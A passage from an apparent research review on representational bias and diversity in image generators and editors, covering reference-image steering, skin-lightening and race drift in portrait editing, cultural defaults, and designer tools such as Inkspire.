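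D = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

n is the number of possible groups, and each p is one group's share of the pictures. The score is 0 if every picture shows the same group and 1 if all groups have equal shares. For gender, a set of 20 pictures scores 0.29 if it is split 19 to 1 and 0.81 if it is split 15 to 5. The table gives averages over 80 occupations.

| | Age | Gender | Skin tone |
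|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 alone | 0.220 | 0.273 | 0.224 |
| Groups named in the prompt | 0.426 | 0.766 | 0.334 |
| Closest matches, without the fairness steps | 0.417 | 0.582 | 0.439 |
| FairRAG | 0.559 | 0.800 | 0.416 |
| The photographs FairRAG chose | 0.546 | 0.902 | 0.526 |

The gains over the unaided model are large for age, gender and skin tone. A score for all three together rose from 0.188 to 0.438. Even 20 pictures that all showed different combinations of the three would score only about 0.63, because there are 120 possible combinations.

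For gender, prompts that named the groups, such as "This person is 55-year old, dark-skinned, female", scored only slightly below FairRAG, which uses reference images. The references made more difference for age and skin tone, perhaps partly because the written prompts had only three phrases for skin tone, while a photograph can show any shade.

In Shrestha and colleagues' results, simply taking the closest matches raised all three scores, and for skin tone it did slightly better than the full system. They nevertheless warn that this doesn't improve fairness, because the collection of photographs is biased too. But a biased collection can still be more varied than a model's output, as Basu and colleagues found for things such as houses and cars.

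The generated pictures were less varied than the photographs. The gender score fell from 0.902 to 0.800 and the skin tone score from 0.526 to 0.416. The model's defaults may have caused some of this loss, but a single token also can't encode everything in a photograph. The labels add uncertainty, since CLIP classified gender and another program estimated skin tone from the face's average colour, which depends on the lighting.

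ITI-GEN, a method from 2023, uses small sets of reference pictures to learn extra vectors for the prompt in advance, so the user doesn't need a photograph when generating pictures. Shrestha and colleagues point out that ITI-GEN has to learn a separate vector for each concept, whereas FairRAG uses the same small layer for any photograph.

### Steering towards the average of a set

FairRAG uses one reference per generated picture. A model can also use a set of references at once, and the result then depends on what those references have in common. *Follow the Mean* (Curvo, Zhdanov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is so for flow models.

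At each step, a flow model in effect predicts the average of all the finished pictures that the current noisy one could become. If x is the noisy picture at time t (0 for pure noise and 1 for a finished picture) and μ is that average, the model moves x in the direction

(μ − x) / (1 − t)

A set of references has an average too. The program calculates μ_ref, a weighted average that favours the references most similar to x, and replaces μ with

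(1 − γ)·μ + γ·μ_ref

where γ sets the strength of the references. The network doesn't change and needs no further training. In tests with a small version of FLUX.2, this added about 2 percent to the running time.

The formula moves every property of the picture towards the references' average. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number records how pink an elephant is and another how bright the background is. The model predicts 0.1 for pink and 0.3 for brightness, while a set of pink elephants photographed against white averages 0.9 and 1.0. With γ at 0.25, the new values are

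pink: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

brightness: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.475

The formula does not separate the colour the user wanted from the background that came with it. Differences within the set mostly cancel out. If half the elephants face left and half face right, the average is not skewed towards either side.

Curvo and colleagues saw this happen with the light backgrounds of their pink elephants. They also made references for prompts about number and position by arranging pictures of single objects in a grid, and the grid's white borders appeared in the output. An automatic quality score fell for those two kinds of prompt and rose for the other four. The researchers think the borders are the most likely cause of the drop, but they didn't repeat the test without them.

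### More zebras and less variety

The same method can make one attribute more varied while making the pictures less varied overall. Curvo and colleagues generated 50 pictures of "an animal in a savanna" with each of several reference sets. They measured diversity by averaging LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, over all pairs.

| Reference set | Pictures showing a zebra | Diversity (LPIPS) |
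|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.592 |
| 20 zebras | 100% | 0.426 |
| 11 zebras and 9 other pictures | 70% | 0.487 |
| 2 zebras and 18 other animals | 24% | 0.526 |
| 20 blurred, low-quality zebras | 62% | 0.241 |
| 20 household objects | 0% | 0.477 |

Without references, the model never drew a zebra. Two zebras among 20 references were enough to produce 12 of them, so a small minority in the set can bring back something that the default leaves out. The shares don't match, however: 10 percent zebras in the set led to 24 percent in the output, and 55 percent led to 70 percent. A designer who wants women in half of the pictures can't assume that a set with half women will produce them. (This test used one prompt and one set of each kind.)

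Every set of reference images, even the household objects that had nothing to do with the prompt, made the pictures more alike than they were without references. On a larger test of 553 prompts about objects, colours and positions, the references raised the share of correct pictures from 80 to 91 percent, but pictures from the same prompt kept only 71 percent of their usual diversity.

References can also weaken the effect of an explicit request. For the prompt "a pink elephant in a jungle", using a set of reference images of ordinary elephants reduced a CLIP-based score for pinkness from 0.064 to 0.024. If a designer asks for something unusual but supplies references that show the usual version, they may partly override the prompt.

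### Learning which parts of a reference to use

To use references more selectively, Curvo and colleagues also trained a separate model on pictures of animals. It compares the unfinished picture with the references patch by patch, using a learned measure of similarity, and a further network then fills in the details. During training, the model had to reconstruct each picture from the other references in its group, so it couldn't succeed by copying the original.

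Both methods received a set of images that all had white backgrounds. The simple averaging method reproduced the background, while the trained model kept the look of the animal and left the background out. This result comes from a single illustrated example. The trained model also has no access to the user's intent, so a designer who wanted the white background might not get it.

The trained model's diversity rose quickly up to about a hundred references and then levelled off, whether the references were cats, dogs or both. Curvo and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that another cat or dog usually resembles one already in the set, so it adds little. The figure of a hundred isn't a general rule. With the simple averaging method, diversity increased most between one reference and two, and was still rising slowly at 128. A hundred similar photographs probably add less than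 a few that differ in important ways.

### One reference, or several alike

The averaging method also shows how copying can arise. The weight of each reference r in the average is proportional to

exp(−|x − t·r|² / (2(1 − t)²))

At t = 0, all references have the same weight. As t approaches 1, the divisor shrinks and the closest reference gets nearly all the weight. If the squared distances to two references are 1 and 2, the closer one gets 88 percent of the weight at t = 0.5 and more than 99.99 percent at t = 0.8. Curvo and colleagues soften these weights, reduce the references' strength over time and switch them off at t = 0.85. When they kept the strength high until late in the process, the output came much closer to individual references.

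With these precautions, they found no sign of direct copying. A copy-detection program compared each of 2,212 pictures with its references, and none reached a similarity of 0.85. The average similarity was 0.525, compared with 0.342 for pictures made without references. A set of references can therefore make the output less varied even if the model doesn't copy any one picture.

When a model has only one reference image, there are no others to average out its accidental features. Tsai, Chang and Ding (2026) ran into this in *REDiff-AD* when they generated pictures of damaged factory products to train inspection software. They wanted many different versions of a defect, such as a scratch, but when they gave an editing model from the FLUX family one example, it tended to repeat that example's shape.

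They reduced the copying by changing the attention calculation, in which keys determine where the model attends and values determine what it takes from there. They removed the part of the keys that matched the outline of the defect and left the values alone, so a new scratch could keep the original's texture but take a different shape. The average LPIPS difference between pictures of the same defect rose from 0.28 to 0.30, a small gain. Nobody has shown that the same change would help with portraits or chairs.

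Worse pictures can also produce a higher diversity score. The most varied method that Tsai and colleagues tested scored 0.39, but its pictures were much further from real defects, by a standard measure of realism, than those from the researchers' own method.

Copying also occurs in pictures closer to ordinary design work. In *RefDiT*, Mishra, Karanam and Subramanyam (2026) used references containing several objects and asked for a new scene that borrowed from only one of them. When a prompt called for a person with a tool like the one in the reference, several existing methods drew nearly identical copies of the original person, although only the tool mattered. In another case, Google's Gemini image model added a teapot from the reference that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Mishra and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a problem that their own method addresses and don't report how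 often it happens.

### Several references at once

In *MultiRef*, Chen and colleagues tested whether the order of the references matters, though they didn't measure copying. When they reversed the order for one model, ACE, its errors in following depth maps and sketches roughly doubled. A designer who gets a poor blend of two pictures could therefore try reversing their order before replacing either one.

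In other systems tested, a language model looks at the references and writes instructions for a separate image model. On requests from a Photoshop forum, these systems produced the best-looking results, but they kept too little of the references. Claude with Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.765 for image quality, slightly above the human editors' 0.733, but only 0.462 for faithfulness to the supplied pictures, compared with the editors' 0.706. The image model again has to fill in whatever the written instructions omit, probably with its defaults.

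### How similarity scores reward copying

Researchers often judge reference-based methods by how similar the output is to the reference, usually measured by the cosine similarity of the two pictures' CLIP vectors. An exact copy of the reference gets the maximum score of 1.

Suppose the reference shows a dog on a sofa and the prompt asks for the same dog on a beach. A good picture has to replace the sofa, which lowers its CLIP similarity to the reference. A model that ignores the prompt and returns the dog on the sofa scores higher. The high CLIP similarity that Ye and colleagues reported for IP-Adapter therefore shows that the output was close to the reference, but not that it differed in the ways a user would want.

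Mishra and colleagues' results show that this score does little to separate good methods from bad ones. They compared it with CLIP's measure of how well the picture fits the prompt and with the share of attributes, such as colour and material, that the relevant object kept.

| Method | Similarity to the reference | Fit with the prompt | Attributes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDEdit | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
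| K-LoRA | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| RefDiT | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.84 |

SDEdit and Gemini differ by only 0.03 in similarity, but Gemini kept more than twice as many of the relevant attributes. SDEdit starts from a noisy copy of the whole reference, so its pictures can resemble the reference overall while failing to give a new cup the colour of the mug in the reference. Mishra and colleagues devised the attribute score themselves, and another language model calculates it from a fixed list of words. RefDiT's lead over GPT-5 was less clear in a survey of 45 people, where 28 percent of answers preferred RefDiT and 48 percent rated the two about equal.

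A similarity score can also be high when the model has copied the wrong things. In *FINER-PERSONALIZATION RANK*, Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods, including IP-Adapter and FLUX.1 Kontext, on individual animals, birds and cars. One generated zebra stood in the same position as the zebra in the reference, against much the same background. Its similarity score was almost perfect, but its stripes, which distinguish one zebra from another, were wrong.

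Kilrain and colleagues propose a ranking test instead. They mix real photographs of the animal with photographs of similar animals and sort them all by similarity to the generated picture. The score is 1 if every photograph of the right animal ranks above all the others. CLIP does poorly even when a real photograph replaces the generated picture. It gave photographs of the same animal an average similarity of 0.925 but scored only 0.485 on the ranking, because it rates other zebras almost as highly. A program trained to recognise individual animals scored about 0.8 on real photographs and averaged 0.345 on the generated pictures.

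The ranking test is better at detecting lost details, but it doesn't penalise copying either. When a model copies large parts of the reference, as if only editing it, the result can get an almost perfect score. Kilrain and colleagues therefore advise against using the ranking alone. A fuller test would also check whether the picture follows the prompt, how much pictures made from the same reference differ, and whether any of them is a near copy.

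### Choosing what to vary

FairRAG made the people in generated images more varied in age, gender and skin tone because Shrestha and colleagues had chosen those three attributes and had labels for them on every photograph. The system didn't balance other attributes, such as disability, body type or workplace. If most photographs of doctors in the collection show well-equipped hospitals, the selection doesn't change that.

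Designers who collect references by hand face the same difficulty. Suppose a designer gathers 20 photographs of chefs of many ages, half of them women, but all in white jackets in steel restaurant kitchens. With the averaging method, this set would weaken the model's default to male chefs but make steel kitchens more likely. Other methods would probably do something similar, although nobody seems to have tested this. Dai and colleagues found the same limit when working with words, as their software could reduce a stereotype only when it had information about which one to correct.

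The range of pictures also depends on how a designer uses the set. Blending all 20 photographs into every picture favours what they share, while using a different photograph for each picture, as FairRAG does, preserves more of their differences. Anyone with an ordinary editing model can use this second method by changing the reference between pictures.

References can correct a default if someone knows what to vary and chooses a set that varies in those respects. A designer who hasn't noticed that every chef in the generated pictures works in a steel kitchen has no reason to look for a photograph of a chef at a street stall.

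## Stereotypes that return when a supplied picture is edited

Editing models often change a person's skin tone, hair and features, even though the supplied photograph shows these details and the model doesn't have to fill them in. This identity drift is easy to miss because the edited picture usually still looks like a good photograph.

Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes a woman with a rare skin condition who found that an AI edit of a workplace photograph had smoothed away the signs of it. Caldwell (2026), in *Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company*, reports that a Nigerian-Australian model is suing a former employer, alleging that it used AI to "whitewash" him for advertisements. He says the software lightened his skin and eyes (Michelle, 2026, *Nigerian-Australian Model Says AI Lightened His Skin And Eyes*). Single cases can't show how often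 drift happens, and in a disputed case somebody may have asked for the change. Researchers can address both problems by editing many portraits with the same instructions.

### Eighty-four portraits and twenty instructions

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three open editing models (FLUX.2, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) on 84 portraits from FairFace, a public dataset of faces labelled by race, gender and age. They chose one portrait for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, so each racial group had 12. Each model carried out 20 instructions on every portrait, producing 5,040 edited pictures in total.

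Ten of the instructions gave the person an occupation, such as senior executive, medical specialist, housekeeper or athlete. The other ten concerned disability, illness, ageing or hardship. None asked for a change of race, skin tone or gender. (One instruction does hint at gender, because it places the person in an area marked for pregnant people. For the 42 portraits of men, turning the man into a woman would be a fairly reasonable response.)

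Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each edited picture with the original and scored the changes from 1 to 5. For skin tone, 3 means no change, 4 slightly lighter and 5 much lighter. For race, 1 means no change, 3 means that some features changed ambiguously, and 5 means a complete change. Seo and colleagues counted a race score of 3 or more as a race change.

By these scores, 62 to 71 percent of the edited pictures showed lighter skin, depending on the editor. The figure was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black portraits, 54 percent for East Asian ones and 44 percent for White ones. Race changes were less common but more uneven:

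| Race of the person in the original | Average | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 13.8% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 13.7% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 12.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 11.6% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 5.6% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

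Averaged over the three editors, 14 percent of the edits to Indian portraits changed the person's apparent race, compared with 1 percent for White portraits. The averages for Latino and Middle Eastern portraits were within a percentage point of the Indian average, and Qwen-Image-Edit changed apparent race most often in Southeast Asian portraits. The difference between White portraits and the rest is therefore much clearer than any ranking of the other groups.

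In one case, an image-editing model changed a picture of a Black woman in her thirties to show her as a chief executive, but also lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed her hair texture. In another, an edit that made an Indian man in his fifties a surgeon also lightened his skin and narrowed his nose. Both edits followed the instructions well, so a check that looked only for the requested change would have passed them.

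The editors also sometimes made little or none of the requested change. This happened in 21.6 percent of Step1X-Edit's pictures, 6.2 percent of FLUX.2's and 3.0 percent of Qwen-Image-Edit's. It may partly explain Step1X-Edit's lower rate of race change, since a model that barely edits a picture is less likely to alter the face.

### How much lighter the faces became

The lightening percentages are probably too high. When the two automatic judges differed by one point, Seo and colleagues averaged their scores and rounded halves up. A picture with scores of 3 (no change) and 4 (slightly lighter) therefore counted as lighter, while one with scores of 3 and 2 (slightly darker) counted as unchanged. Under the same rule, race scores of 2 and 3 counted as a race change.

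People saw only about a third as much skin lightening as the automatic scores indicated. Thirty online workers rated 500 of the edited pictures, with three people rating each one. On a scale where 3 means no change, their average skin tone scores were 3.18 to 3.22, depending on the editor, while the automatic scores for the same pictures were 3.46 to 3.64. Their scores for race change were close to the automatic ones.

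The difference between racial groups remained in the human ratings and was statistically significant (p < 0.001 across all groups, and p = 0.020 for White portraits against the rest). This matters because the automatic judges' instructions included the person's labelled race, which could have influenced their scores.

With 12 people per group, though, a few unusual photographs could change a group's result. Seo and colleagues did not match the portraits for lighting, background or clothing. They present the figures as a diagnosis of these three editors, not as an estimate of how often drift happens in everyday use.

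The 44 percent figure for White portraits suggests that some of the lightening is unrelated to race. Editing models may brighten pictures in general or make them look more polished. *FreqEdit* (2025) reports that Nano Banana, Google's image editor, shifts the colours of the whole picture over repeated edits. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) compared automatic ratings of how attractive pictures were before and after editing. After three edits, GPT-Image-1 had changed the rating by 2.18 points from an original of about 4.4, while the later GPT-Image-1.5 had changed it by only 0.15. Newer versions don't always change the rating less, since Nano Banana changed it by 0.88 points and Nano Banana 2 by 1.57.

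A pale face also has less room to become lighter than a dark one, so Indian and Black portraits would change more even if an editor pulled every portrait towards the same bright studio look. Comparing skin colour with something neutral in the same picture, such as a grey wall, would help separate general brightening from a change to the person. Seo and colleagues recommend colour measurements for future work but did not make them.

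Brightening can't explain a narrower nose or a different hair texture. A more plausible cause is that the model shifts edited faces towards those common in its training pictures. Tuning for human preferences may add to this shift, since such tuning can make generated faces lighter-skinned. Seo and colleagues do not claim a particular cause, because they did not vary the training data, the tuning or the sampling.

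### Gender and occupation

A supplementary test produced the audit's highest figures. Seo and colleagues gave two of the editors portraits of a man and a woman together, along with one of 50 sentences about occupations from WinoBias, a collection for testing gender bias in language models. FLUX.2 moved towards the stereotyped gender for the occupation in 84 percent of cases and Qwen-Image-Edit in 86 percent.

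These figures are weak evidence about stereotypes, because most of the sentences specify the gender. Forty of the 50 contain "he", "his", "she" or "her", and the pronoun always fits the stereotype. For example, an editor that draws the nurse as a woman in "The nurse is very nice to patients so the chief thanked her" is following the text. To measure the stereotype, the researchers would have to rerun the 40 sentences with the other pronoun, or report the ten sentences without these pronouns separately.

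The 20 instructions in the main test contained no such pronouns, and their average gender-change scores were 1.20 to 1.41, where 1 means no change. Human raters gave slightly higher averages, from 1.34 to 1.50. These averages could hide a minority of large changes, but the supplied portrait evidently determined the person's gender in most cases. When a model draws a nurse or an executive from text alone, the occupation has much more influence on the person's gender.

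### Describing the face as well as showing it

Seo and colleagues also tested a remedy by repeating 500 of the edits with a description of the person placed before the instruction. Gemini wrote the descriptions from the photographs, covering skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features such as wrinkles or glasses. One begins "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". The descriptions avoid naming a race because the name might introduce its own associations.

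The researchers report the effect by racial group only for FLUX.2, the editor with the most drift. Race-change scores fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian portraits, 0.56 for East Asian portraits and 0.06 for White portraits. Skin tone scores fell too, by 0.72 points for Black portraits and 0.03 for White ones.

The descriptions contained almost nothing that the photographs didn't already show. If the photograph alone had determined how the model drew the person's features, repeating them in words should have made no difference. The improvement suggests that a supplied face strongly influences the image, but that the model's associations with the rest of the instruction still affect it.

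Another possible explanation is that the added sentence, which begins with "Maintain", makes the model change less of the whole picture, including the face. The average score for carrying out the instruction fell by 0.43 points when the description was present. Testing a sentence of similar length that asks the model to maintain the picture but doesn't describe the person would show how much the description itself contributes.

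The size of the improvement is also doubtful. Before the remedy, FLUX.2's average race-change score was 1.62, and the lowest possible score is 1. The average over a balanced set of portraits therefore can't fall by more than 0.62 points, yet the seven reported reductions average 0.87. The reductions may have been measured only on cases with visible drift, but the paper doesn't describe such a selection. There is better evidence that the descriptions help than for how much they help, because human raters also saw less identity drift with them.

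Naming a skin tone in a text prompt does not reliably produce it. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested three text-to-image models with prompts that named a skin tone and varied the hairstyle, lighting, clothing and background. SDXL had trouble with dark skin, and the other details in the prompt often influenced the skin tone in the images. In an edit, the photograph and the description support each other, which may be why using both works better than using either alone.

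A designer can write such a description in a minute, but has to know it's needed. People whose portraits drift most need it most, so Seo and colleagues argue that developers should make image editors preserve a person's appearance by default. When the instruction doesn't involve the face at all, masking the face is safer than describing it.

### Changes to hair, hats and glasses

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026), a much larger study, found a different kind of bias. It used six models to edit 1,066 photographs of celebrities. Each photograph went through sequences of four edits, such as making the hair crimson red, adding a stetson or turning the head to the left, which produced about a million pictures in total.

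They asked whether each edit succeeded, whether the face remained recognisable, and what else had changed. For most models, success hardly depended on who was in the picture. In the larger of their two source datasets, CelebA, the average scores for men and women differed by less than 3 points out of 100 for every model except FLUX.1 Dev. That model was built mainly to generate pictures, and it edited them badly whoever was shown.

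A face recognition program measured how recognisable each face remained by comparing it with other photographs of the same celebrity. For example, if the similarity starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 over the four edits, the drops from the starting value are 11, 22, 28 and 33 percent, and the average drop is about 24 percent. Most models had average drops between 22 and 33 percent. Only two models showed a consistent gender or skin tone bias in at least one of the datasets. Qwen-Edit preserved women's faces less well than men's, and FLUX.1 Dev preserved dark-skinned people's faces less well than light-skinned people's. Age bias was more widespread, as most models preserved older faces less well than younger ones in CelebSET, the smaller dataset.

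The bias was clearest in unrequested changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, recorded eight features before and after each edit, including hair colour, hair type, beard, hat and head position. If the instruction asked for red hair and the person also gained stubble, the stubble counted as one unrequested change. The table shows unrequested changes per 100 edits when the instructions mixed hair, accessories and head position.

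| Editor | Dark-skinned men | Group with the next most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 39.0 | Light-skinned men, 21.5 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | 41.4 | Light-skinned men, 24.3 |
| Bagel-Edit | 42.8 | Light-skinned men, 29.1 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 46.4 | Dark-skinned women, 35.0 |
| Qwen-Edit | 52.1 | Light-skinned men, 31.6 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 101.3 | Light-skinned men, 81.1 |

Dark-skinned men also had the most unrequested changes in nearly all the separate tests of hair, accessories and head position. Older faces usually had more such changes than younger ones.

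Some of the gap between men and women may come from the list of features, since two of the eight are beards and moustaches, which give the editors more to change on a typical man's face. That doesn't explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men, but the models' defaults might. When the instruction asked for a bob cut, several editors also made the hair straight or brown. Those extra changes can remove the colour and texture of black curls but have no effect on hair that is already straight and brown. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the pattern.

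Nair and colleagues did not track skin tone, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the skin lightening in the portrait audit. Their instructions were also narrower. A model can follow "make the hair red" by changing only the hair, while "present the person as a senior executive" can lead it to redraw the clothes, pose, setting and expression, and the face may change along with them. Both tests used real photographs, and in both the editors carried out most instructions but also made changes that were not requested, more often for some groups than for others.

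The evaluation has weaknesses. The skin tone labels are only "light" and "dark", and the dark-skinned group has 16 men and 15 women. The program that recorded the features agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. Editors may also preserve celebrities better than unknown people, because photographs of celebrities are common on the web.

### The default country

Editing can change a scene as well as a person. In *Exposing Blindspots*, many of the researchers behind the portrait audit tested generation and editing across China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. They used five families of open models and 36 subjects, such as houses, weddings, snacks and farmers. Each subject had traditional, modern and undated versions, and some prompts named no country.

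To compare countries, the researchers turned each generated picture into a CLIP vector, reduced the vector to two numbers and sorted the pictures into clusters. They then compared the share of each country's pictures in each cluster. If a is the cosine similarity of two countries' lists of shares, and b is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ), then

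closeness = 2ab / (a + b)

For example, with a = 0.94 and b = 0.85, the closeness is 0.893. A score of 1 means the pictures are spread over the clusters in the same proportions.

The pictures for the United States were closer to those for prompts without a country than any other country's were, with a score of 0.892. This was the highest score of any pair, followed by China and Korea at 0.888 and Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864, but the margins of error overlap, so the order of these three pairs is uncertain. Two numbers leave out most of what a picture shows, so a high score doesn't mean that the pictures look the same.

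The default picture also looks modern. The researchers calculated whether each picture was more similar to the "traditional" or the "modern" pictures of its subject. Pictures of the United States and pictures whose prompts named no country leaned modern in all five models, while pictures of the other countries mostly showed no clear lean. A prompt for a house that mentions neither a period nor a country is therefore likely to produce something modern and American-looking.

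### Five rounds of editing

The researchers next tested whether editing could make a picture represent a given country better. They applied an instruction such as "Change the image to represent traditional wedding in India" five times, each time to the previous result. Seventeen people who knew the countries well, two or three for each, rated the original and the results of rounds one, three and five. They judged only pictures of their own country and scored image quality and cultural representation separately, and the researchers averaged the scores.

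CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, barely moved. It rose by less than 1 percent on average between the original and the fifth round. The human ratings collapsed for most models and countries:

| Country | Change in rating, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Change in rating, average of the other four editors |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | −10.4% | −66.7% |
| United States | −7.9% | −65.8% |
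| China | −2.4% | −62.5% |
| Korea | +2.3% | −59.5% |
| India | +0.9% | −25.5% |
| Kenya | −1.2% | −21.4% |

The researchers describe this as an erosion of cultural detail. The table doesn't fit that description well, because the ratings fell as much for the United States as for Nigeria. If the editors had been pulling every scene towards an American default, ratings for the United States should have fallen least. The small declines for Kenya and India may reflect the raters, since each country had its own group of two or three, and one group that small can easily be more lenient than another.

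General damage from repeated editing more likely explains much of the fall. *Banana100* (2026) reports that when 13 pictures were edited up to 100 times in a row, mainly with Nano Banana Pro, small flaws built up into visible noise and greenish tints. Automatic quality scores could rank the results in the opposite order from people. *Agent Banana* (2026) adds that areas nobody asked to change drift towards the model's default texture and style. This is a return to a default look rather than to a default country.

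Stable Diffusion 3.5 seems to be the exception, but it also changed the pictures least, according to an automatic measure of visual difference. An editor that barely changes pictures will keep its ratings but won't be very useful.

The steepest fall usually came between the first and third rounds, so a designer who stops after one edit will avoid most of the damage. Nair and colleagues advise against making more than three or four edits in a row. Putting all the changes into one instruction would avoid editing an already damaged copy, although *EdiVal-Agent* found that some models, including Nano Banana, follow instructions better when given one at a time.

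CLIPScore stayed level partly because it measures whether a picture contains what the prompt mentions, so a picture of a wedding can score well even if the clothes are wrong. The researchers built a stricter measure in which one language model writes yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia articles and another answers them by looking at the picture. In the main results, this measure matched the human raters' choice of best picture in 73.8 percent of cases and worst picture in 83.7 percent. The paper's more detailed breakdown gives mostly lower figures, so the measure's reliability is uncertain.

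Every starting picture in this experiment was generated by a model from the same family as the editor, so it already contained that family's defaults. A creator's own photograph of a wedding contains details that no model invented, and the experiment can't show how quickly editing would remove them. The two studies of faces are better evidence for that situation because they began with real photographs.

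### Flags and palettes in place of detail

In another test, the researchers began with a green mannequin on a white background and added one thing at a time: the country's capital as a background, a sign with the capital's name in the local language, a typical food, modern clothes and traditional accessories. The text on the signs was often gibberish, and image quality fell as the edits accumulated. Accessories received the lowest quality ratings, but they were always added last, so their position in the sequence may explain the low ratings as much as their difficulty does.

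The researchers also asked two editors to restyle whole scenes with a single sentence, such as "Transform this image into the Nigerian style." The editors kept the composition and poses but often left clothes, buildings and signs unchanged. Qwen-Image-Edit tended to add flags or change the palette to colours associated with the country. Adding a flag makes the picture match "Nigerian" when a program compares it with the prompt, even though a Nigerian viewer would still see a foreign street.

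The editing models often turned scenes into drawings or paintings when the target was a country other than the United States, but kept them photorealistic when the target was the United States. The word "style" in the prompt can fairly be read as asking for a painting, but the difference between countries is harder to explain because the prompt was otherwise the same. This part of the study examined examples and did not count how often the difference occurred.

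When the target was an African or Asian country, the editing models often kept the original skin tone and features of the people in the picture. *Exposing Blindspots* treats this as a failure to adapt the scene. For a designer working from a photograph of a real person, keeping those features is correct, because moving someone to Lagos doesn't change their race. The result also shows that editing models can preserve a face while changing much of the scene, which makes it harder to dismiss the unrequested changes in the portrait audit as an unavoidable side effect of editing.

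## Whether designers who supply references explore more widely

Designers who can supply pictures, sketches or colours may find it easier to ask for something unusual, but they may also stay close to what they supplied. Researchers have built several tools that accept more than words. Most studies of these tools asked designers what the tools were like to use, and only some measured how varied the resulting ideas were. Hardly anyone has measured whether designers fixate on their references.

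### A moodboard as a prompt

Designers often start a project with a moodboard, a collage of pictures, colours and materials that sets a direction. *DesignPrompt* (Peng, Koch and Mackay, 2024) presents a tool that uses a moodboard as the prompt for an image generator. Users combine pictures, colours and text in a single request and can then adjust the results. Twelve professional designers tried both this tool and a text-only interface.

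Peng and colleagues found that the mixed prompts encouraged designers to explore and helped them express what they wanted. Designers preferred different kinds of input depending on how much control they felt they had and whether they wanted inspiration or a specific picture. They also developed their own ways of using the tool, including a prompt pattern meant to produce novel but consistent results.

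The study looked at how well designers could express their intentions, whether the results matched their expectations and how transparent the system seemed. These measures describe the experience of using the tool, but they don't show whether the designs became more varied or whether anyone copied from the moodboard. The study also predates the current editing models.

### What a reference adds and what it invites people to copy

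A picture can convey an intention that the designer can't put into words. Tao, Liang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experienced designers for *DesignWeaver*, who said few clients can describe what they want. Instead, clients bring photographs, rough sketches and fabric swatches, or circle the parts of a drawing they dislike. *FocusGen* (2026) relates this difficulty to the "Gulf of Envisioning", the idea that people can only prompt for what they can already envision.

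Designers can also struggle to describe what they want when they have already seen an example of it. In preparatory research reported in *IdeaBlocks* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), a participant generated drawings of a soft cloud and liked their wide range of styles. She then added "soft drawing style" to a prompt for a boy with his head and legs sticking out of a cloud, but the phrase didn't specify that she wanted variety, and she got a set of similar pencil drawings.

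But a reference is also an example, and a designer may copy more of it than intended. A photograph of a chair in the right shade of green also shows the chair's legs, arms and proportions, and these may come to mind when the designer looks for ideas. A green swatch shows the colour and leaves less to copy. Designers in earlier experiments fixated less on partial photographs than on whole ones, so narrow references may also be safer with image generators, though this is an inference.

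The designer also has to find the reference, and will probably look for something they already have in mind. *FocusGen* similarly criticises existing tools for helping with "known unknowns" but not bringing up perspectives the designer hadn't thought to look for. Choi and colleagues argue that a reference image can push someone towards a single target too early. Both points are plausible, but neither is an experimental result about references.

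### Sketches, analogies and rougher pictures

In a preparatory session for *Inkspire*, seven designers at a large car company complained that typing prompts felt unnatural. They also found generated pictures "too complete" to build on, so they tended to use them unchanged or discard them. The researchers built a sketching tool to address both complaints.

The designer names a product and an abstract quality, such as a protective car. A language model suggests concrete things with that quality, such as a tortoise or a bunker, and the designer picks one and starts to draw. After every stroke, Stable Diffusion generates a new picture, and ControlNet makes it follow the lines drawn so far. The program reduces this picture to a faint outline and places it under the drawing, like an image under tracing paper.

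A single line specifies very little about a car, so the tool follows the first strokes loosely. After n strokes, it sets the guidance scale to

G(n) = 7 − 4 × 0.5^(n/3)

which gives 3 for a blank canvas, 5 after three strokes and about 6.6 after ten.

Six professional designers and six novices designed a lamp on the theme of serenity and a chair on the theme of fluidity. They used Inkspire for one and a plain version of ControlNet for the other.

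| Average | Inkspire | Plain ControlNet |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, self-rated from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 3.83 |
| Inspiration, self-rated from 1 to 7 | 5.92 | 4.00 |
| Similarity of a person's prompts (higher means more alike) | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Pen strokes | 17.3 | 59.8 |

Both tools accepted sketches, so sketch input can't explain the difference. The gain came from some combination of the analogies, the outlines and the new picture after every stroke, but the researchers didn't test these separately.

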